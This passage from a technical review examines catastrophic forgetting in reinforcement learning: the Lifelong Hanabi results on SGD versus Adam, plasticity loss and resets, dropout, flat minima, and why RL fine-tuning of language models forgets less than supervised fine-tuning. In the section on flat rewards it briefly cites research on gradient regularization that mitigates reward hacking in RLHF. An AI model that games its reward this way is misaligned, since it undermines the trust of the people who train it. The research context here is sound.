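Bengio and colleagues measured interference as the inner product of the gradients for two examples, which approximates how learning one changes the loss on the other. Networks with low interference tended to generalise well in image classification, but in value-based reinforcement learning low interference more often went with memorisation. On Atari games, a Q-learning update changed the loss on neighbouring moments of play by less than a tenth as much as supervised training did. An agent might therefore preserve old estimates because it has stored situations separately rather than because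 it has found a wide minimum.

Training a model on data it generates itself can also reduce forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robot models. At similar performance on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of what the models could already do. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this to a smaller change in the model's output probabilities, measured by KL divergence. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. These comparisons concern the source of the training data, so they don't show whether the 2020 recipe would help.

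### The Lifelong Hanabi test

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which two to five players try to build ordered stacks of cards in each colour, for a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone else's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. Good players therefore learn conventions about what a hint or a move implies. Two agents can each play very well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, because they have learned different conventions.

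Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, turned this into a test of forgetting in which each task is a new partner. They first used self-play, in which an agent plays with copies of itself, to train more than 100 agents with different learning methods, network designs and random seeds. They then took one agent as the learner and trained it with five others in turn, keeping the partners' weights frozen so that only the learner changed.

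The learner was a recurrent Q-learning agent, whose network has a memory of earlier moves. It was already good at Hanabi, but in the "hard" version of the test its scores with its five partners started low. The researchers also tested it with an easier set of partners and with a sequence of ten, but their results table covers only the hard set.

They evaluated the learner in two ways. In the zero-shot test, it played with each partner without further training. In the few-shot test, it first trained with that partner for 50 updates, which is very little practice given that the evaluations were 5,000 updates apart. The few-shot score therefore resembles the relearning measure discussed earlier.

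Nekoei and colleagues set out to test the recipe from Mirzadeh and colleagues. They varied these settings:

- Adam or SGD with momentum of 0.8
- batches of 32 or 128
- exponential learning-rate decay from a high initial rate of 0.2 or 0.02
- dropout in the feed-forward or recurrent layers

This differs from the 2020 experiments, which used SGD throughout. Nekoei and colleagues also list larger batches among the "stable" settings, whereas the original recipe uses small ones.

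### The results

The table shows the final score, averaged over the five partners, and then forgetting, on a scale where 1 is a perfect game. Online EWC keeps one combined estimate of which weights matter for playing with earlier partners, while ordinary EWC keeps a separate estimate for each partner. The multi-task learner trained with all the partners together.

| Method | Adam, zero-shot | SGD, zero-shot | Adam, few-shot | SGD, few-shot |
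|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.39 / 0.60 | 0.51 / 0.16 | 0.50 / 0.46 | 0.51 / 0.15 |
| EWC | 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.60 / 0.29 | 0.50 / 0.11 |
| Online EWC | 0.55 / 0.27 | 0.47 / 0.12 | 0.63 / 0.17 | 0.48 / 0.12 |
| Replay | 0.44 / 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.05 | 0.54 / 0.19 | 0.50 / 0.05 |
| A-GEM | 0.37 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.57 / 0.39 | 0.52 / 0.12 |
| Multi-task | 0.71 / 0 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.77 / 0 | 0.66 / 0 |

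SGD reduced zero-shot forgetting with every sequential method, usually by a lot, and replay with SGD forgot least. SGD also gave the higher zero-shot average in four of the five comparisons. The exception was online EWC, which reached 0.55 with Adam, the highest average of any sequential method.

Averaged over the five sequential methods, SGD led Adam by about 0.06 without few-shot practice, but Adam led by about 0.07 with it. The naive Adam agent gained 0.11 from practice and almost caught up with the naive SGD agent, which gained nothing. If an agent can practise briefly when an old partner returns, online EWC with Adam looks much better than any of the SGD methods.

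Larger batches improved scores only negligibly, which is better described as no effect. Nekoei and colleagues interpret this as agreeing with the 2020 advice to use small batches, but if small batches protected old conventions in this game, you would expect batches of 128 to do noticeably worse.

### Did SGD protect old conventions or learn fewer of them?

The benchmark defines average score and forgetting in the same way as the image experiments, so we can again add forgetting back to estimate the average best score. With five partners, this is the final average plus 0.8 times the forgetting:

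| Method | Average best, Adam | Average best, SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| EWC | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Online EWC | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| Replay | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| A-GEM | 0.86 | 0.61 |

The naive Adam agent averaged almost 22 points out of 25 with its partners at its peak, then lost most of what it had gained. The naive SGD agent peaked at only about 16. It forgot less than the Adam agent, but about two-thirds of that difference comes from its lower peak and the rest from its better final score.

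Multi-task training, which should give an upper bound, supports the same conclusion. With Adam, it beat naive training by 0.32, but with SGD it scored 0.50, slightly below naive training at 0.51. Removing forgetting didn't help the SGD agents, so forgetting can't be what held them back. They probably needed more training or a better learning rate.

But weaker learning doesn't fully explain why SGD forgot less. The naive SGD agent and the Adam agent with replay both had an average best score of 0.64, but the SGD agent forgot 0.16 and the Adam agent 0.25, even though only the Adam agent could revisit old games. This is the best evidence in the study that SGD protects old conventions, although the comparison involves two different methods, and the table gives averages over three runs without error bars.

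Scores with unfamiliar partners also suggest that SGD agents learned something useful. At the end of training, Nekoei and colleagues tested their agents with 20 others they had not been partnered with. SGD agents generally did better than Adam agents, and replay with SGD produced the largest improvement among the sequential methods. In a separate comparison, replay raised an agent's average score with these unfamiliar agents from 8.2 to 16.3 out of 25, close to the 17.9 that multi-task training reached. The replay agent probably used SGD, judging by the names in the researchers' experiment log, and it could not have nearly doubled its score if it had hardly changed.

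The same replay agent's score when playing with copies of itself fell from 23.9 to 20.9, and the multi-task agent's fell by the same amount. The replay agent's forgetting score of 0.05 doesn't include this drop, because it covers only play with the five partners. Some loss may be unavoidable when an agent gives up private conventions for ones that work with others.

SGD's weak learning in Hanabi may not carry over to other kinds of reinforcement learning. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) compares SGD with AdamW in reinforcement learning on language models and describes the SGD results as "surprisingly strong" in its subtitle. The learning-rate schedule may also have contributed to the weak learning in Hanabi. If the SGD agents' learning rate decayed with each partner, they would have become less and less able to learn new ones, as happened to the stable networks on Rotated MNIST.

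### What Nekoei and colleagues didn't test

The paper gives no separate scores for learning-rate decay or dropout, and neither do the two accompanying sources. The code repository, chandar-lab's *Lifelong Hanabi*, has options for the optimiser, batch size, initial learning rate and decay, but none for dropout. The public experiment log, *Lifelong Hanabi Experiments*, groups its runs by method and optimiser, and its only separate ablations vary the amount of stored experience and the number of few-shot updates. The SGD results could therefore be due to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, or both.

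Nekoei and colleagues also didn't measure curvature or displacement, so their results can't show whether SGD found wider minima. With momentum of 0.8, the theory limits sharpness to 18 at a learning rate of 0.2 and 180 at 0.02. If the high rate works by flattening the solution, agents trained at 0.2 should reach much flatter solutions than those trained at 0.02, and forget less when both train with the next partner in the same way. Someone could test this with the released code. However, the findings on DQN give some reason to doubt that sharpness would follow the limit so closely.

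A fairer comparison would also tune the learning rate separately for each optimiser and compare agents that had reached the same score with each new partner. Plotting a learning-forgetting frontier for each optimiser would be a good way to do this. So far, one set of SGD runs has learned less and forgotten less than one set of Adam runs, and the two results could be points on the same frontier.

### Later work with changing partners

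*Towards Few-shot Coordination* (Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up from much the same group, studied how quickly Hanabi agents adapt to new partners. Agents trained with Adam needed millions of games to adapt well. The researchers measured adaptation regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and a perfect score, summed over all the games so far.

The best learning rate for adaptation was about 0.0001, slightly above the original 0.0000625. Much lower rates produced little adaptation, and rates that were too high slowed it. The best batch size depended on how the two agents had been trained. An agent trained by independent Q-learning did better with smaller batches when it adapted to a partner trained by off-belief learning. When the off-belief agent was the one adapting, a moderate batch of about 256 worked best.

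Some settings with no counterpart in the 2020 recipe also mattered. Running fewer games in parallel gave the agent more updates for each move it observed, which helped until the stored games became too similar. A smaller replay buffer also helped at first, probably because it discarded outdated experience sooner. Discarding that experience could easily increase forgetting, but the study measured only adaptation to the new partner, not whether the agent could still play with earlier ones.

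Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, studied forgetting in Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup together. One agent was paired with eight frozen partners in turn. It forgot sharply whenever the partner changed under plain fine-tuning, but much less with online EWC. Every run used Adam with a learning rate that fell from 0.001 to 0.0001. This decay wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but without a constant-rate comparison we can't tell whether it helped. The paper's ablations varied the network's design and what the EWC penalty covered, but not the optimiser, batch size or dropout.

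Their experiments with changing kitchens, however, are a good reason not to rely on short sequences. After ten kitchens, ordinary EWC scored 1.60 and online EWC 1.55, where 1 is the best that a single cook could do. After 100 kitchens, online EWC still scored 1.45, but ordinary EWC had fallen to 0.23 because its accumulated penalties constrained the network too much for it to learn. Exponential learning-rate decay also restricts later learning, so five Hanabi partners may be far too few to show how much the recipe would hinder learning in an agent that keeps meeting new partners.

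## What do other reinforcement-learning experiments say about these settings?

Most other experiments on these settings measured how much reward an agent earned or how well it could still learn, not what it forgot. They suggest that parts of the 2020 recipe can harm an agent, since dropout often lowered rewards and a learning rate that falls too far stops the agent from adapting. In language models, reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but gentler fine-tuning settings remove much of the difference.

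### Primacy bias and loss of plasticity

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents tend to overfit their first experiences, which they gather while still playing badly, and then learn poorly from later ones. The researchers call this primacy bias.

The clearest demonstration used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an agent with one network that chooses actions and others that estimate their value. The task was to make a simulated four-legged robot run. SAC normally updates its networks once per step in the environment. Here, it collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then returned to normal training. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps.

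Bad data can't fully explain this kind of failure. In another experiment, a SAC agent that made nine updates per step performed poorly, but a fresh agent that started with the same stored experience soon learned to run well. The failing agent had collected adequate data but could no longer learn from it. Nikishin and colleagues measured only reward, but the result is fairly direct evidence of lost plasticity.

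Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network's weights at intervals while keeping the replay buffer. These are SAC's average scores over ten simulated control tasks:

| Updates per step | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |

Extra updates on the same data harmed the agent without resets and helped the one with them. At one update per step, the agent with resets seems to have done worse than the one without, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

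Resetting is nearly the opposite of the 2020 recipe, because it deliberately discards learned weights. It works because the agent can relearn from the experience stored in its buffer. When the researchers also emptied the buffer, the agent had to start almost from scratch.

The 2024 survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers first attributed plasticity loss to early overfitting, then turned to causes they can measure directly, such as units that stop responding, growing weights and redundant features. Plasticity loss also occurs in supervised learning. Dohare and colleagues showed in 2024 that networks can gradually lose the ability to learn over a long series of tasks, and that continually reinitialising a few little-used units prevents this.

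Preserving old knowledge can hurt an agent because much of that knowledge is wrong. If an agent plays the rest of the game badly, it might value a move at 2, but the same move is worth 10 once it plays well. A setting that held the estimate near 2 would reduce forgetting but also lower the agent's reward. In the image benchmarks, however, the right answers to old tasks never change. Retention is most useful to an agent that moves between tasks and may have to return to an earlier one.

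### Adam when the targets change

Updating the older copy of the network that computes an agent's targets is like changing the task slightly, and Adam keeps its running averages from before the update.

*Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL* (2023) tested clearing Adam's running averages after each update of the target network. It used DQN and Rainbow, an extension of DQN, on 12 Atari games, and repeated the Rainbow test with other optimisers. It measured game scores, not forgetting. *Do We Need Adam?* cites it as evidence that stale averages hinder learning.

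*Adam on Local Time* (2024) proposes a milder change, which keeps the averages but restarts Adam's step count, t, when the targets change. Adam uses the count to correct for averages that start at zero, so each step is proportional to

$$\frac{m/(1-0.9^t)}{\sqrt{v/(1-0.999^t)}}$$

After thousands of steps, both corrections are close to 1. Restarting the count at t = 1 multiplies m by 10 and v by 1,000, which cuts the step to about a third. In the earlier example, where a weight's gradient jumped from about 0.01 to 1, Adam's first step was 3.0 times the learning rate and later steps reached 6.5 times. With a restarted count, the first step would be 0.95 times the learning rate and later steps would never exceed the learning rate. Smaller steps just after a task change should also reduce forgetting, but this remains a prediction because the method's purpose is to improve learning.

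Nikishin and colleagues found that resetting only the optimiser had almost no effect. This needn't conflict with the Atari work, because they reset it only ten times during training. Adam's longer running average covers about 1,000 updates, so ten resets could affect only about 10,000 updates out of hundreds of thousands.

### Hidden learning-rate decay

In a normalised network, the effective learning rate falls as the weights grow (see the discussion of weight decay). If the weights reach ten times their original length, the effective learning rate falls to a hundredth of its original value. The example schedule for the 2020 recipe, which multiplies the learning rate by 0.8 after each task, would take about 21 tasks to reduce it that much.

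Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2024) argue in *Normalization and effective learning rates in reinforcement learning* that this hidden decay can make an agent stop learning too early. Their method, Normalize-and-Project, adds normalisation layers and keeps rescaling the weights so that the effective rate stays constant unless the experimenter chooses to decay it. The method made networks more robust to changing data in artificial tests of plasticity and on Atari games, learned singly or in sequence.

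These tests mainly measure whether a network keeps learning. The hidden decay may also have protected what the network learned from earlier games, as deliberate decay does in the 2020 recipe, so removing it could increase forgetting.

### Batch size

Agents with a replay buffer typically make a fixed number of updates per step in the environment, so smaller batches don't mean more updates, as they do in supervised training. Batch size still determines how often an agent reuses each experience. An agent that makes one update every four steps uses each experience about eight times with batches of 32 and about twice with batches of 8.

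*Small batch deep reinforcement learning* (2023) found that agents that learn values from a replay buffer often score higher with smaller batches, which may be because the noise helps or because reusing data less reduces primacy bias. That finding concerns reward rather than forgetting. In Lifelong Hanabi, which did measure forgetting, batch size made almost no difference.

### Dropout and weight decay

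Dropout causes a particular problem for policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions the agent has taken. PPO, one of the most common, divides an action's current probability by its probability when the agent chose it. Dropout may switch off different units each time the network computes these probabilities. An action could have a probability of 0.5 when the agent chose it and 0.1 during the update, giving a ratio of 0.2 even though no weight had changed.

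*Consistent Dropout for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) solves this by recording which units were off when the agent acted and switching off the same ones during the update. On simulated robot tasks, this stabilised PPO and a related method, A2C, at every level of dropout tested. A dropout probability of 0.5 still noticeably reduced their rewards.

Dropout can bias a value network's targets if it is active when the network computes them. Q-learning computes each target using the highest estimate among the available actions. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and dropout independently moves each estimate up or down by 1 with equal probability. The higher estimate then averages 10.5, so the target is too high on average.

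Nikishin and colleagues tested dropout and L2 penalties on SAC and on DrQ, an agent that learns from images. The table gives average scores for each method at the best of several strengths.

| | No regularisation | Dropout | L2 penalty | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 501 | 219 | 412 | 656 |
| DrQ | 569 | 492 | 463 | 762 |

Dropout more than halved SAC's score. None of the 11 L2 penalty strengths tested let the agent recover after it had overtrained on its first 100 data points. These experiments each used a single task, so dropout could still protect old skills when the task changes. However, a low forgetting score could also mean that the agent learned less in the first place.

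### Flat minima and flat rewards

Flat minima may help a network both retain old learning and learn new things, two goals that often conflict. *PLASTIC* (2023) reports that flatter minima helped networks adapt to new kinds of input in artificial tests on CIFAR-10 photographs. Adapting to new answers for the same inputs depended more on how well gradients passed through the network. An agent that combined methods for flattening minima and improving gradient flow did well on Atari games and simulated control. These experiments measured plasticity and reward, not forgetting, but flat minima should reduce forgetting too.

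Newer work looks for flatness in the reward instead of the loss. If J(w) is the expected reward of an agent with weights w, the sharpness-aware objective becomes

$$\max_w\ \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} J(w+\epsilon)$$

so the agent looks for weights whose neighbours all earn a high reward. *SHAPO* (2026) adapts this idea to safe exploration, where an agent must avoid dangerous actions while it is still learning.

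A flat reward can also make an agent robust to errors in its actions. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a version of a proof of this by Lee and Yoon (2025). A small change in the weights shifts the agent's average action, and the shift is larger when the action is more sensitive to the weights. If an action changes by 2 for each unit change in a single weight, and the reward stays steady for weight changes of up to 0.05, the reward should stay steady for action changes of up to about 0.1. The proof assumes that the randomness in the agent's actions is fixed.

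*Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes itself as the first attempt to use SAM in the later training of language models. It reports that SAM counteracts reinforcement learning's tendency to concentrate a model's answers on a few possibilities.

A flat reward surface would address the earlier problem of reward dropping sharply near wide minima of the loss. But these papers are about robustness, safety, unintended ways of earning reward and variety in answers, rather than forgetting. A test of forgetting would train an agent with a flat reward surface and an ordinary agent to the same score on one task, then train both on a second task and compare how far their scores on the first task fall.

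### Buffer size, target updates and training frequency

In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) measure forgetting in reinforcement learning using an unusual definition that doesn't require an earlier task. They make many copies of a network and train each for 40 updates on data that include the network's own predictions. They then compare the copies' combined predictions with the original's. Because the network's own predictions add nothing new, any change counts as lost information.

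They applied this to a DQN agent learning CartPole, in which a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. For all three settings they varied, an intermediate value worked best:

| Setting | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the replay buffer | High, unstable forgetting, as recent data replace older data | Moderate forgetting and slower learning, because much of the data is outdated |
| Speed of target updates | Little forgetting, but hardly any learning | Less stable forgetting, as the targets keep shifting |
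| Frequency of training | High, unstable forgetting and weak learning | Unstable forgetting |

A larger buffer therefore doesn't always protect an agent better, even though replay is usually a good defence against forgetting. However, these results come from one very simple game.

They also fitted a small network to 40 points on a noisy sine curve. Larger batches reduced forgetting up to a size of about 10, and higher momentum increased it. The batch-size result conflicts with the 2020 recipe, but there was no second task, so a wide minimum could not have offered any protection. Training was fastest with momentum of 0.9, which caused more forgetting than lower values did. By this definition, some forgetting seems to be a normal part of efficient learning.

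### Why reinforcement learning may forget less in language models

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a language model with 3 billion weights, on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For reinforcement learning on the language models, they used GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for moving away from the original model.

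Researchers trained dozens of models with reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, varying the learning rate, batch size and schedule, and plotted each method's best trade-offs between learning a new task and keeping older abilities. With reinforcement learning, older abilities stayed almost unchanged as the new task improved. With supervised fine-tuning, improvement came with a substantial loss of older abilities, especially in mathematics.

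To find out why, they built a small version of the problem. A network first learned to recognise clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. It then trained only on the digits. The researchers checked how well different measures of change predicted what it forgot about clothing:

| Measure of change | Variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
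|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Change in weights, adjusted for their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Total absolute change in weights | 0.34 |

KL divergence also predicted forgetting in the language models, though less well (R² = 0.71).

These results point to a small change in behaviour rather than a wide minimum. The importance-adjusted measure is a rough version of the second-order formula for forgetting, and it did much worse than KL divergence. But the two explanations are related. For a small change Δw,

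$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta w^\top F\,\Delta w$$

where F, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the model's outputs on the new task are to each change in the weights. A low KL divergence therefore means that the weights moved mostly in directions that hardly affect those outputs. Shenfeld and colleagues didn't measure sharpness, so the width of the original minimum could still matter.

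Reinforcement learning tends to keep KL divergence low because it trains on answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two correct answers, A and B, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. Keeping only the correct answers, in their original proportions, gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, with a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. If the supervised examples always give B, the divergence is 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training finds the correct solution with the smallest divergence. The proof uses the divergence from the new model to the old one, but the best predictor of forgetting in their experiments was the divergence from the old model to the new one.

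The best evidence for their explanation is a supervised test. They worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its original behaviour, and training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on answers from a network trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting earlier ones. The answers a model learns to give seem to affect forgetting more than whether it learns them from rewards or examples.

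*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found that forgetting depends on the training examples. After fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3, which comes from a different developer, forgot much more broadly than a smaller Qwen3 model. On a set of difficult science questions, the fine-tuned Qwen3 model even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

*Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) proposes an explanation based on how far the weights move. Supervised fine-tuning moved them much further than reinforcement learning did in every layer, which could overwrite what reinforcement learning had taught. This distance may contribute, but weight changes predicted forgetting only weakly in *RL's Razor*, which suggests that distance alone is a poor explanation.

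### Do gentler settings close the gap?

*Retaining by Doing* found that supervised fine-tuning usually needed a high learning rate to do well on the new task, which caused severe forgetting. With a lower rate, the model forgot less but performed worse on the new task, even after more passes through the data.

In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues repeated some of these experiments on Llama models with 8 billion and 1 billion weights. They cut the learning rate by a factor of five or ten and reduced the batch size from 128 to 16 or 32. Each cell in the table below gives the gain on the new task, then the change in older abilities, both in percentage points.

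| Model and new task | Supervised, original settings | Supervised, gentler settings | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, following instructions | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, following instructions | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

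The gentler settings removed most of the forgetting in every case. With these settings, the larger model retained about as much after supervised fine-tuning as after reinforcement learning, though supervised fine-tuning taught it less about following instructions. The smaller model still retained more after reinforcement learning.

The size of each update seems to matter more than the sum of the updates. Smaller batches mean more updates, so in three of the four comparisons the sum of the learning rates over all updates was about 1.6 times as large with the gentler settings. Less total movement therefore probably doesn't explain the result, which fits the researchers' finding that the distance the weights moved didn't distinguish runs with catastrophic forgetting.

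Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for the results of *RL's Razor*, because its supervised runs included learning rates as low as 0.00001 and batches as small as 16. Those values worked well for Joshi and colleagues on tool use, though their model had 7 billion weights rather than the 3 billion in *RL's Razor*.

Training on the model's own answers still has an advantage when the new task is hard to learn with gentle settings. Joshi and colleagues also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that can see the correct example guides each word. When they allowed a loss of at most 3 points on older abilities, self-distillation raised the bar-exam score by 18.5 points and supervised fine-tuning raised it by 7.3. On chemistry and tool use, the two methods were about equal. Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates,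 but took about 1.9 times as much computation.

### SGD in reinforcement learning on language models

SGD learned poorly in Hanabi, but *Do We Need Adam?* found that it worked well for reinforcement learning on language models. Across three models, each tested with two limits on answer length, plain SGD's average score on mathematics and science was 0.2 to 2.6 points higher than AdamW's in five of six comparisons and 1.4 points lower in the other. On coding, its first-attempt success rate was about 8 points higher. SGD needed a much higher learning rate than AdamW, so switching optimisers without retuning would give a misleading result.

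The paper suggests that momentum is less useful in reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers, which keep changing. In supervised fine-tuning, the new gradient pointed in almost the same direction as Adam's running average, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. In reinforcement learning, the similarity was about zero. Very noisy gradients could also produce a similarity near zero, even if the training data stayed fixed.

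On the 8-billion-weight model, SGD noticeably changed only about 0.01% of the weights, compared with about 9% for AdamW. Changing fewer weights might reduce forgetting, but the study measured only task scores. Shenfeld and colleagues found that sparse updates in their own models came from rounding in a low-precision number format. With higher precision, the sparsity disappeared but performance was identical, so the number of changed weights may be a poor guide to forgetting.

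### Forgetting within one task

Reinforcement learning can also make a language model forget how to solve problems from its current training set. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracked this on 500 mathematics prompts. The models kept learning to solve more problems, but they also lost some solutions and didn't recover them. These losses limited the improvement in single-attempt accuracy, and the chance of solving a problem at least once in 32 attempts fell.

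The estimated losses on coding prompts were small, but adding replay still improved both single-attempt accuracy and the success rate over 32 attempts in all three models tested. Comparisons that measure only unrelated older abilities would not detect this kind of forgetting.
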